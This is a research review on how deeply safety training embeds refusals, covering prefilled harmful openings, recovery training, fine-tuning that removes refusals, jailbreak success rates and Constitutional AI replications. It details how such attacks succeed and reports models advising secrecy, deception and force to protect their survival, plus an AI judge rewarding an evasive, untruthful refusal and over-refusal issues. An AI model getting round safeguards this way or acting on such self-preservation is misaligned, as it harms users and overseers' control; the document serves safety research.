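Refusal depth means whether an assistant recovers once someone has supplied the opening of a harmful answer, and whether its refusals persist after further training. The early papers tested neither. Bai and colleagues had people and models judge answers that their assistants had written from the first word. Lee and colleagues measured the AI labeller's agreement with people, the win rate and the harmless rate, none of which involves changing the start of an answer or the model's weights. Evidence about depth therefore has to come from later work on other models, and from what the early training methods would be expected to teach.

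### Why ratings of whole responses barely detect it

Suppose that an answer counts as harmful only if the assistant begins to comply and then carries on. Then

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(carrying on after a harmful opening)

Take two assistants that each refuse at the outset in 99 of 100 samples. After a harmful opening, one carries on 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Ordinary sampling finds harmful answers 0.9 percent of the time from one and 0.1 percent from the other. The usual formula for how many responses each assistant must give, at a 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, is

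n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one assistant gives harmful responses 0.9 percent of the time and another 0.1 percent, evaluators would need about 1,200 responses from each to detect the difference. If evaluators write the harmful opening of each response themselves, ten responses from each assistant would reveal the gap about 95 percent of the time.

Google measured its harmless rate on at most about 700 conversations. Over that many, one assistant in the example would give about six harmful answers and the other about one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's absolute harmfulness score used enough responses, but averaging hides rare failures. Even if every harmful answer scored the maximum of 4, the two assistants would average 0.036 and 0.004.

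Google's assistants gave harmful responses far more often than this, but the harmless rate still depends only on the product of how often an assistant opened harmfully and how often it then carried on. The RLAIF assistant, with 12 percent harmful responses, could have opened harmfully in 12 percent of conversations and always carried on, or opened harmfully in 24 percent and turned back in half of them.

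### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, introduced the analysis that later studies of refusal depth build on. They compared two small chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat from Meta and Gemma-7B-IT from Google, with the pretrained models behind them. For 330 harmful requests, they took harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. They then went through each answer token by token and measured

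D(chat model's next-token probabilities ‖ pretrained model's next-token probabilities)

given the request and the part of the harmful answer written so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Anthropic also used to penalise drift during training. Here it measures how much safety training changed the model's predictions at each point.

The chat models' next-token predictions diverged from the pretrained models' far more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on. Once the answer was under way, the two sets of models made similar predictions.

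This could partly be an artefact, because the later words of a fluent answer are often easy to predict, so any two models will tend to agree on them. Qi and colleagues therefore also ran a recovery test, in which they supplied the first tokens of harmful answers, let the chat models continue, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced almost no harmful answers when given only the requests. When also given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, roughly the length of "Sure thing, you can use", it answered harmfully 42 percent of the time.

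The researchers also tried a fix, which they call safety recovery examples. Each example contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then an abrupt refusal. In one, the answer starts with the first step of building a bomb and breaks off with "I cannot fulfill your request." The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal. Half the time the refusal came right after the request, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests with its own original answers.

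| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Both columns use the same openings, so the low rates on the right show that GPT-4 was not rating answers as harmful simply because of the harmful text the researchers had supplied. The original model's refusals were not entirely shallow, since 43 percent of its answers did not count as harmful even after 40 harmful tokens.

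Recovery training also helped against attacks that don't supply the start of the answer. One attack appends a string of characters that a search algorithm has chosen to make the model begin by agreeing. Its success rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 65.6 to 19.0 percent. Another attack samples many answers under different settings until one goes wrong, and its success rate on its own test set fell from 84.3 to 1.0 percent. The model became only slightly less useful, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

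A further experiment suggests why safety training stops so early in an answer. Qi and colleagues started the answers of the pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent. A model pretrained on enough text can already continue a refusal, so safety training can produce good scores by changing little more than the first words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

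### Longer openings

Recovery training seems to move the problem further into the answer without removing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) began models' answers with up to 2,500 tokens from a GPT model they had deliberately trained to misbehave. On a standard set of harmful requests, an opening of only 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100 percent to below 10 percent, including for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) was more resistant, but refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens.

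With 500 tokens supplied, Google's Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3 percent of the time on each of four sets of requests. A version trained with Qi and colleagues' method to refuse in the middle of an answer did so 47 to 61 percent of the time. That is a large improvement, but far from the near-complete recovery Llama had shown after 40 tokens.

These figures probably understate recovery somewhat. Zhang and colleagues read only the next 50 tokens and counted a refusal only if they found phrases such as "I cannot", so an assistant that changed course by explaining why hacking a neighbour's wifi is wrong could count as a failure. The longest openings also matter less in practice, since an attacker who has 500 tokens of harmful instructions needs the assistant less. An opening of 5 or 25 tokens contains almost no harmful information, and in 2024 Anthropic's interface for Claude let users supply one.

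Chat models mark the start of each assistant turn with a few special tokens. When Zhang and colleagues inserted these tokens again in the middle of a harmful answer, many models stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95 percent, even after 500 harmful tokens. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at those tokens detected nearly all the harmful answers, so the models had the information they needed to stop even though they continued in ordinary generation.

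### Does stronger preference training reach deeper?

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured how deeply refusals were embedded by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of responses, one preferred over the other, without a separate preference model. They compared standard DPO, which takes the pairs in random order, with a version that starts from easy pairs. A pair is easy if the untrained model's answer resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. The second version trains in three stages of increasing difficulty, and after each stage the penalty for drifting is measured from the newly trained model instead of the original.

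They took 200 unsafe responses that they had held out from training and calculated, for each token t,

suppression(t) = log P(token t before training) − log P(token t after training)

This measure tracks only the token that appears in the unsafe response, unlike the divergence used by Qi and colleagues. Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, total suppression was about three times as large with the staged method as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. If the logarithms are natural, standard DPO made a typical unsafe token there about 27 times less likely, and the staged method made it about 8,000 times less likely.

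Kumar and colleagues describe this as deeper alignment, which is true in the sense that suppression between positions 20 and 100 grew 2.7-fold. Total suppression grew slightly more, so the staged method strengthened suppression along the whole answer and did not shift it towards the later part. Some of the increase could be due solely to resetting the drift penalty twice, which lets the model move further from where it began.

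The behaviour did improve. When the researchers supplied harmful openings, the attack succeeded less often on every model:

| Model | No safety training | Standard DPO | Staged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Tripling the suppression roughly halved the average success rate, so suppression predicts recovery only loosely at best. A model can become thousands of times less likely to produce a given token and produce another harmful wording instead. The experiment was also narrow, because the researchers started from models whose safety training others had removed and adjusted only a small set of added weights.

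The standard DPO figures may overstate how deeply refusals were embedded in the early assistants, because neither stage of Constitutional AI directly trains against complete unsafe responses as DPO does. DPO lowers the probability of every token in those responses, including tokens that follow a harmful opening.

### Do refusals survive further training?

Training on harmful examples can quickly remove most of a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four, and 87.9 percent after six. Those six updates used each example about four times.

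Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens, where the aligned model had given harmful answers the lowest probability and the updates were therefore largest. To test whether this mattered, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones. With the penalty, the rate of harmful answers was 4.6 percent instead of 88.9 percent. This is good evidence that this model's refusals depended heavily on its opening words. The penalty works as a defence only when the developer controls the fine-tuning, because an attacker with a copy of the weights would leave it out.

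Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also make a model less safe, though the size of the effect varies widely. After fine-tuning on a dataset of dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 23.4 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent. A Gemma model's rate rose only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent after training on the same data. The two models' harm rates on plain requests were almost equal before fine-tuning, so those rates did not predict the difference.

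A model that can recover from a harmful opening may still lose its refusals in later fine-tuning. The Llama model with recovery training rarely continued a harmful opening, yet fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its refusals. It held up better than the original under harmless fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues found that 50 training steps on ordinary instructions cut the refusal rate of a recovery-trained Gemma 2 from 90 to 10 percent when they supplied a harmful opening of 100 tokens. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier fine-tuning tests used plain requests, whereas this one also required the model to recover from a harmful opening. The ability to recover may be more fragile than the ability to refuse at the start.

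### What Constitutional AI's training format predicts

Constitutional AI's critique-and-revision step looks a lot like recovery, but Bai and colleagues left the harmful drafts out of SL-CAI's training data. The model never saw an answer that began "Sure thing" and then changed course. The two kinds of training minimise different losses:

Constitutional AI: −log P(revision | prompt)

recovery training: −log P(refusal | prompt, first k tokens of a harmful answer)

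A model's ability to criticise a harmful answer does not make up for this unless the model is prompted to use it. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether its answer so far was harmful, its refusal rate on the 500-token openings rose from almost nothing to between 95 and 99 percent.

The training did include some practice at recovering between turns. Anthropic's red-team prompts were partial conversations, and in some of them an earlier assistant had probably already agreed to help. SL-CAI learned to give a harmless answer at the next turn. Zhang and colleagues create a similar situation when they insert the tokens that open a new turn. SL-CAI would therefore probably recover fairly well at the start of a turn but poorly in the middle of an answer.

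Reinforcement learning probably added little. As Qi and colleagues point out, the assistant learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal it almost never gets the chance to recover from anything else. Google's version of the algorithm shows why even the harmful answers that do occur teach mostly about openings. Lee and colleagues gave a reward only when the response was complete, and weighted the update for each token by

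final reward − reward expected at that point in the response

Suppose a refusal gets a reward of 2, the answer with the wifi app gets 0, and the assistant refuses three times out of four. The expected reward before the first word is then 1.5. If the assistant writes the app answer, the opening words get a weight of about −1.5. After "Sure thing, you can use", the expected reward is close to 0, so the rest of the answer gets almost no weight. The assistant therefore learns not to start that way. It would learn to turn back partway through an answer only if it sometimes did so and got a higher reward for it.

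None of this depends on whether people or a model supplied the preferences, so there is little reason to expect AI feedback by itself to produce deeper refusals than human feedback. The starting point could matter more. HH RLHF started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, which would have begun its responses harmfully more often than SL-CAI, the starting point for RL-CAI. HH RLHF would therefore have had more opportunities to learn to recover from a harmful opening. RL-CAI's refusals could have been shallower than HH RLHF's even if RL-CAI scored better with crowdworkers.

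Explained refusals complicate the prediction. HH RLHF's "I can't answer that" gives a model only a few tokens to learn from. An explanation gives it many more, and they are specific to the request, such as those about the neighbour, privacy and legal trouble. To produce them, the model may have to represent what is wrong with the request, which could help it stop in the middle of a harmful answer. The revised wifi answer also opens with "Hacking into your neighbor's wifi", so a model trained on such answers cannot rely on a single stock phrase to start every refusal.

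On the other side, every token of an explained refusal follows a harmless opening, so even a long explanation gives the model no practice at continuing from a harmful one. The pretrained Llama model's behaviour also suggests that little is left to learn once a refusal has begun, and some of RL-CAI's extra length was stock wording that could follow almost any request. This second argument seems stronger because it rests on what the training examples contained, while the first assumes that understanding carries over to a situation absent from those examples. Neither argument has been tested on the original models.

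### How to test it

Anthropic could answer this question for its own assistants if it has kept the weights. Anyone else would have to retrain smaller versions. The recovery test would use several hundred held-out red-team prompts, each paired with a harmful draft from the helpful RLHF model. HH RLHF, SL-CAI, RL-CAI and, for comparison, the pretrained model would each continue the same drafts from the first 0, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 100 tokens. People would judge only the text the model added, counting any return to harmless behaviour as recovery, whether or not it contained a phrase like "I cannot". About 385 prompts would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between an assistant that continues the harmful draft 50 percent of the time and one that does so 40 percent of the time. Harmless requests with harmless openings would show whether an assistant breaks off every draft, harmful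 or not.

To find out whether explanations matter, researchers would train four versions of SL-CAI on the same prompts and the same helpful answers, changing only the refusals:

- the original revisions, with their explanations;
- refusals of one short sentence;
- short refusals padded to the original length with generic reassurance;
- the original revisions, half of them placed after the first tokens of the harmful draft.

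If the explained refusals led to better recovery than the padded ones, the cause would be their content. If both led to better recovery than the short refusals by the same amount, the cause would be their length. The last version would show how much depth the method lost by discarding the drafts. It would need no new labels, because Constitutional AI had already produced a request, a harmful draft and a revision for most of its 182,831 red-team prompts. Qi and colleagues needed only 256 such sets.

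To test whether refusals persist, researchers would fine-tune separate copies of each assistant on 100 harmful examples and on ordinary instructions, using identical settings. They would repeat the plain requests and the supplied openings after 2, 4, 6 and 50 updates. Testing both matters because an assistant might keep refusing plain requests long after it has lost the ability to recover from a supplied opening.

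## What did later studies find when they tested more than preference?

Later researchers trained other models with constitutional methods and measured several properties of each, such as how it answered jailbreak prompts, how useful it was on ordinary tasks and how closely it followed its principles. Most of these models were small and open-weight. The jailbreak tests used fixed lists of prompts and no adaptive attackers.

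### One general principle or many specific ones

In a 2023 Anthropic study, Kundu and colleagues asked whether Constitutional AI needs a long list of principles, or whether a model can work out what is harmful from a single instruction to do what is best for humanity. They used models with 175 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the 2022 assistants. They worded the single instruction in nine ways, including as a question about which response was less risky for humanity in the long run.

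Kundu and colleagues were mainly interested in a kind of harm that the earlier work had left out. When a user asked a helpful RLHF model how it would protect something essential to its survival, the model suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The researchers stress that they study what models write and do not assume the models want anything.

Kundu and colleagues trained one preference model with 20 specific principles, four for each of five traits, covering stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. They trained another with nine generally worded principles on the same questions and pairs of responses, so that only the principles differed. This is a much cleaner comparison than any in the 2022 paper. The model trained with specific principles was slightly better at detecting the targeted traits.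 The model trained with general principles was better at detecting conventional harm, such as insults and help with crime, on 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. It did worst on insistence on identity, favouring the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity.

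The next step was to train three assistants by reinforcement learning, all from the same partly trained helpful RLHF model and on the same prompts:

- RL-CAI, whose preference model combined the 2022 harmlessness principles with human choices about helpfulness;
- an assistant whose preference model combined the general principles with human choices about helpfulness;
- an assistant whose preference model used the general principles alone, with no human choices at all.

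Giving all three the same starting point removed one of the main confounds in the 2022 comparison. Others remained because the preference models were trained on different questions, answers from different models, and labels processed in different ways.

Crowdworkers found the second assistant as helpful as RL-CAI and nearly as harmless, even though none of its AI labels targeted conventional harm. This supports the early finding that adding principles made no clear difference to harmlessness scores. A large model seems to need little more than a reminder to avoid conventional harm.

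The drawback is that the model decides what "best for humanity" means. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the interpretation will depend on the culture and language of the training text, and nobody can read it the way they can read a list of rules.

### Which of the measures were new?

Kundu and colleagues again measured harmlessness and helpfulness mainly by crowdworkers' choices between responses, with the same instruction to penalise evasive answers. They also had a preference model score the assistants' answers to 65 questions about power, survival and the other traits. Both general-principle assistants scored much better than RL-CAI. But the preference model had learned from AI choices about the same traits, so it could share mistakes with the assistants it scored. The researchers had also picked the 65 questions because a helpful RLHF model kept failing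 them, which exaggerates any improvement over that model.

Kundu and colleagues also reused the absolute harmfulness score from 2022. The assistant trained without human choices had the lowest harmfulness score of the three. Crowdworkers found it as harmless as RL-CAI halfway through training, but it lost ground in their harmlessness comparisons late in training. Kundu and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the score and the crowdworkers to evasiveness, which may even lower the harmfulness score.

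HH RLHF had shown a similar split in 2022. Here it also appeared in an assistant whose preference model used no human labels, so AI feedback alone does not prevent evasiveness. The assistant trained on the same general principles plus human choices about helpfulness did not become evasive, probably because of the helpfulness data. The same may have been true of RL-CAI in 2022, in which case human feedback was partly responsible for its explained refusals.

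The new measure was a large set of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written for an earlier study. Some tested for behaviour that could be dangerous in more advanced systems. The general-principle assistants did significantly better than both RL-CAI and helpful RLHF on power-seeking, survival, wealth-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. The assistants were about equal on most other subjects.

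Another batch of yes-or-no questions asked whether the assistant would say a given statement. The general-principle assistants answered "no" to almost everything, including a statement that immigrants should be welcome. If half the statements express a trait and half reject it, an assistant that always answers "no" matches the trait 50 percent of the time and looks neutral. In their longer answers, these assistants declined to give any opinion. Kundu and colleagues concluded that questions in this format are not very useful for such assistants.

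RL-CAI's results matter more for judging the early experiments. Its median answer to the question about protecting something essential to survival recommended hiding the thing, making alliances and building up power. Training on conventional harm had reduced such answers a little, but not nearly enough. RL-CAI scored well for harmlessness on red-team prompts but still gave harmful answers of a kind that those prompts hardly covered.

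### A replication on Llama 3-8B

Xue Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang first trained the model to follow ordinary instructions and also used this version for comparison. The model then answered red-team prompts from Anthropic's published data and used Anthropic's principles to criticise and revise its answers. Zhang trained it on 10,000 revised answers. For the second stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between pairs of the model's answers, and Zhang used 5,000 of these choices for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

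| Measure | Before constitutional training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 71% | 42% |
| Usefulness, first turn (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Usefulness, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Usefulness, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The share of harmful requests answered fell by 29 points to 42 percent, a relative drop of about 41 percent. Chance alone would very rarely produce a fall that large, even with only 100 requests. The result supports the early finding that the method makes an assistant more harmless, and Zhang obtained it with a small fraction of Anthropic's data. But an assistant that still answers 42 percent of such requests is far from safe. HEx-PHI is also a fixed list of harmful requests, so the paper's "attack success rate" is closer to Google's harmless rate than to a measure of resistance to a determined attacker.

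Average usefulness on MT-Bench fell by 9.8 percent. Zhang attributes this to the model declining toxic questions, which is hard to accept because MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing and reasoning. Scores also fell by 3 percent on the first turn and 19 percent on the second, whereas a general reluctance to answer would probably have lowered both by similar amounts.

A more likely cause is a fault that Zhang found in the finished model. It sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day and offering more help. Zhang calls this model collapse, though the term usually refers to models getting worse as they train on text generated by earlier models. Many of the revised answers in the training data ended in repeated emojis, and Zhang concludes that the model had learned the repetition and extended it to whole sentences.

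This diagnosis is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by cleaning the data and training again. Training data that failed to mark where an answer ends could cause the same behaviour, and so could too much DPO. Zhang also suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but the experiment can't support that because it included only one size of model. The second stage was not self-improvement either, since GPT-4o made the preference choices. Anthropic's over-trained 52-billion-parameter assistants also had a milder version of the problem, in their stock phrases of comfort.

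In one of Zhang's examples, a user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history. In one answer, the assistant says it can't help because the question would need "an immense amount of research". In the other, it says that bank robbery is a serious crime and that past successes are no reason to celebrate it. The principle was to choose the answer with less toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, and GPT-4o picked the excuse. A single example doesn't show how often this happened, but it shows that an AI judge can reward an evasive and untruthful refusal when the principle doesn't rule that out.

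### An open recipe and 8,000 jailbreak prompts

*Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* is a public recipe for the method from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. An open model drafts and revises answers to red-team prompts from Anthropic's published data, and the recipe includes a tool for generating answers in large numbers. Developers can substitute their own principles, as Hugging Face did to imitate xAI's assistant, Grok.

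*contextual constitutional ai*, a small experiment with a Mistral model posted on the forum LessWrong, followed the recipe and built its preference data by pairing the first answer to each red-team prompt with the revised one. The revision counts as better by default, so no judge compares the two. This AI feedback differs in kind from the choices that trained RL-CAI. Unlike SL-CAI's training, DPO on these pairs also penalises the harmful drafts, which might lead to deeper refusals.

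A later jailbreak test included two of Hugging Face's models, both versions of Mistral 7B with constitutional training, one based on Anthropic's principles and one on the Grok-style principles. The test comes from a short paper reprinted in an appendix to *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), a study in which 43 researchers each carried out an assigned research idea and wrote a short paper about it. The reprinted paper proposes a defence called Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation, in which the model works out how a request could be part of an attack and plans a defence before answering. The two Mistral models were included for comparison, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were safe.

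| Model | Unsafe answers to 8,000 jailbreak prompts | Average toxicity score on 100 toxic prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Mistral 7B | 5,443 (68%) | 0.484 |
| Anthropic's principles | 4,277 (53%) | 0.316 |
| Grok-style principles | 2,176 (27%) | 0.337 |
| Pretrained Mistral 7B with the new defence | 787 (10%) | 0.138 |

The comparison in the first three rows does not isolate the effect of constitutional training on jailbreak resistance. The baseline had received only its initial training on text, according to the paper, so the other two models differ from it in everything they learned about being an assistant. Featherless' *mistral-7b-anthropic* (2024), a hosting company's description of the model based on Anthropic's principles, lists UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference data, alongside the constitutional data. A fair baseline would be a Mistral model with the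 same general training and no constitutional data.

The paper's other results also call for caution. It reports no refusals from the first three models, although the Grok-style model gave 5,824 safe answers to jailbreak prompts. The count may have missed refusals that came with an explanation. Purely pretrained models often continue a prompt instead of answering it, so some of the pretrained model's "safe" answers may have been irrelevant text. It is also surprising that such a model could follow the defence's instructions so well. For two larger models, the safe and unsafe answers under the new defence add up to more than the total number of answers, though the Mistral figures add up correctly.

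The gap between the two constitutional models is more informative because both were trained with the same method. It was 26 points, compared with 15 between the pretrained model and the one with Anthropic's principles. The model whose principles were written to imitate a cheeky chatbot was safer under jailbreaks, while the two were about equal on toxicity. Whatever the cause, knowing that a developer used Constitutional AI doesn't help much in predicting how well the model resists jailbreaks. Both constitutional models still gave unsafe answers to at least a quarter of the prompts.

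In *Trust Me, I Can Handle It*, Rashid, Wang and colleagues (2025) present the same defence at greater length. They write that, unlike most other defences, preference training (including RLHF and Constitutional AI) works against several kinds of threat and lets a model explain a refusal. This agrees with what Anthropic said about RL-CAI, but it is based on a checklist of features, not a measurement.

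### Do trained models follow their principles?

Anthropic measured whether its constitutional assistants were harmless overall but did not report whether they had learned each of the 16 principles. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined principles one at a time, before and after training.

In one later study, researchers gathered 495 candidate rules from AI research, public surveys and psychology, and reduced them to 185 principles in a standard form, such as "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". Llama-3-8B then applied every principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two responses, giving 333,000 comparisons between the model's choice and a person's. Positively worded principles, such as one asking for the most reliable response, matched people's choices better than negatively worded ones, such as one asking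 for the least unreliable.

The pattern reversed after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared trained models' choices with a baseline's and found that the trained models did well on negatively worded principles but poorly on positively worded ones. A developer who selects principles by how well they match human choices could therefore pick ones the model doesn't learn. Matching human choices is also an imperfect guide to harmlessness, because one of the datasets was Anthropic's own, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

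This suggests that a model in the early experiments could score high on harmlessness despite uneven learning. Anthropic gave the judge some principles about what to avoid and others about what to look for, and RL-CAI may have learned the prohibitions better than the ideals. Its comforting clichés would be consistent with this, as a crude imitation of friendliness, but nobody has tested the explanation on RL-CAI itself.

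Kyrychenko and colleagues also looked for a shorter constitution. They took a technique that psychologists use to group survey questions with similar patterns of answers and applied it to the principles, which fell into six groups. A selection of 15 of the 58 principles kept strong results on safety benchmarks without reducing reasoning or maths ability. As with the general principle that Kundu and colleagues tested, a few well-chosen principles can achieve most of the reduction in conventional harm.

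### Over-refusal

Few of these studies checked directly whether their assistants refused too much. MT-Bench would reveal a model that refuses ordinary tasks, but not one that refuses a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The Mistral test counted refusals only on jailbreak or toxic prompts.

The wording of the instructions seems to matter a good deal. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), small models criticised and revised their own answers to harmful requests. Early versions of the critique prompt led models to flag harmless answers and change them needlessly. The researchers prevented this by listing the kinds of harm to look for and telling the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary". They also found that adding a role description to the prompt for Google's Gemma 2 made both its first and revised answers more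 harmful. Anthropic had likewise rewritten some of its principles in 2022 to stop RL-CAI from overreacting. Both cases suggest that a constitution needs testing and revision.

Anthropic treated robustness and over-refusal as separate goals when it built classifiers to guard its assistants. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that improvements to the first prototype kept robustness high while reducing over-refusals and compute use. That result applies to the classifiers, and an assistant trained on a constitution could have a very different balance between robustness and over-refusal.

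### How far do small models stand in for the 2022 assistants?

The open models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 52 billion for Anthropic's largest assistants in 2022. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Kundu and colleagues, who trained preference models of five sizes, from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, on the same data. With the general principles, models got much better at detecting statements about power, survival and similar traits between 52 and 175 billion parameters, and only the largest did well. Even the smaller models learned to recognise conventional harm fairly well. Small-model results are therefore a better guide to how the 2022 assistants handled burglary or insults than to how they handled subtler problems. The 52-billion-parameter models were probably also too small to apply such a general principle to the subtler traits.

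Besides using a smaller model, Zhang used far less data than Anthropic, a much stronger judge, and DPO in place of a preference model and reinforcement learning. Any of these differences could have caused the repeated sentences and the remaining 42 percent of harmful answers, so neither result is good evidence about what small models can learn. The newer models may also have had an advantage, since their pretraining data probably included many chatbot refusals.

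The findings about measurement should carry over best. Evaluators who penalise evasive answers will rank assistants differently from a score that ignores evasiveness, whether the assistants have 8 billion parameters or 175 billion. The direction of Zhang's main result also seems likely to hold, because Anthropic had found the same conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness in its own larger models. The jailbreak rates of the two constitutional Mistral models differed by a factor of two, even though the models had the same size and basic recipe, so neither rate is a sensible estimate for RL-CAI. The rates also can't be used to compare RL-CAI with HH RLHF, because neither Zhang nor the Mistral project trained a matching assistant on human harmlessness labels.
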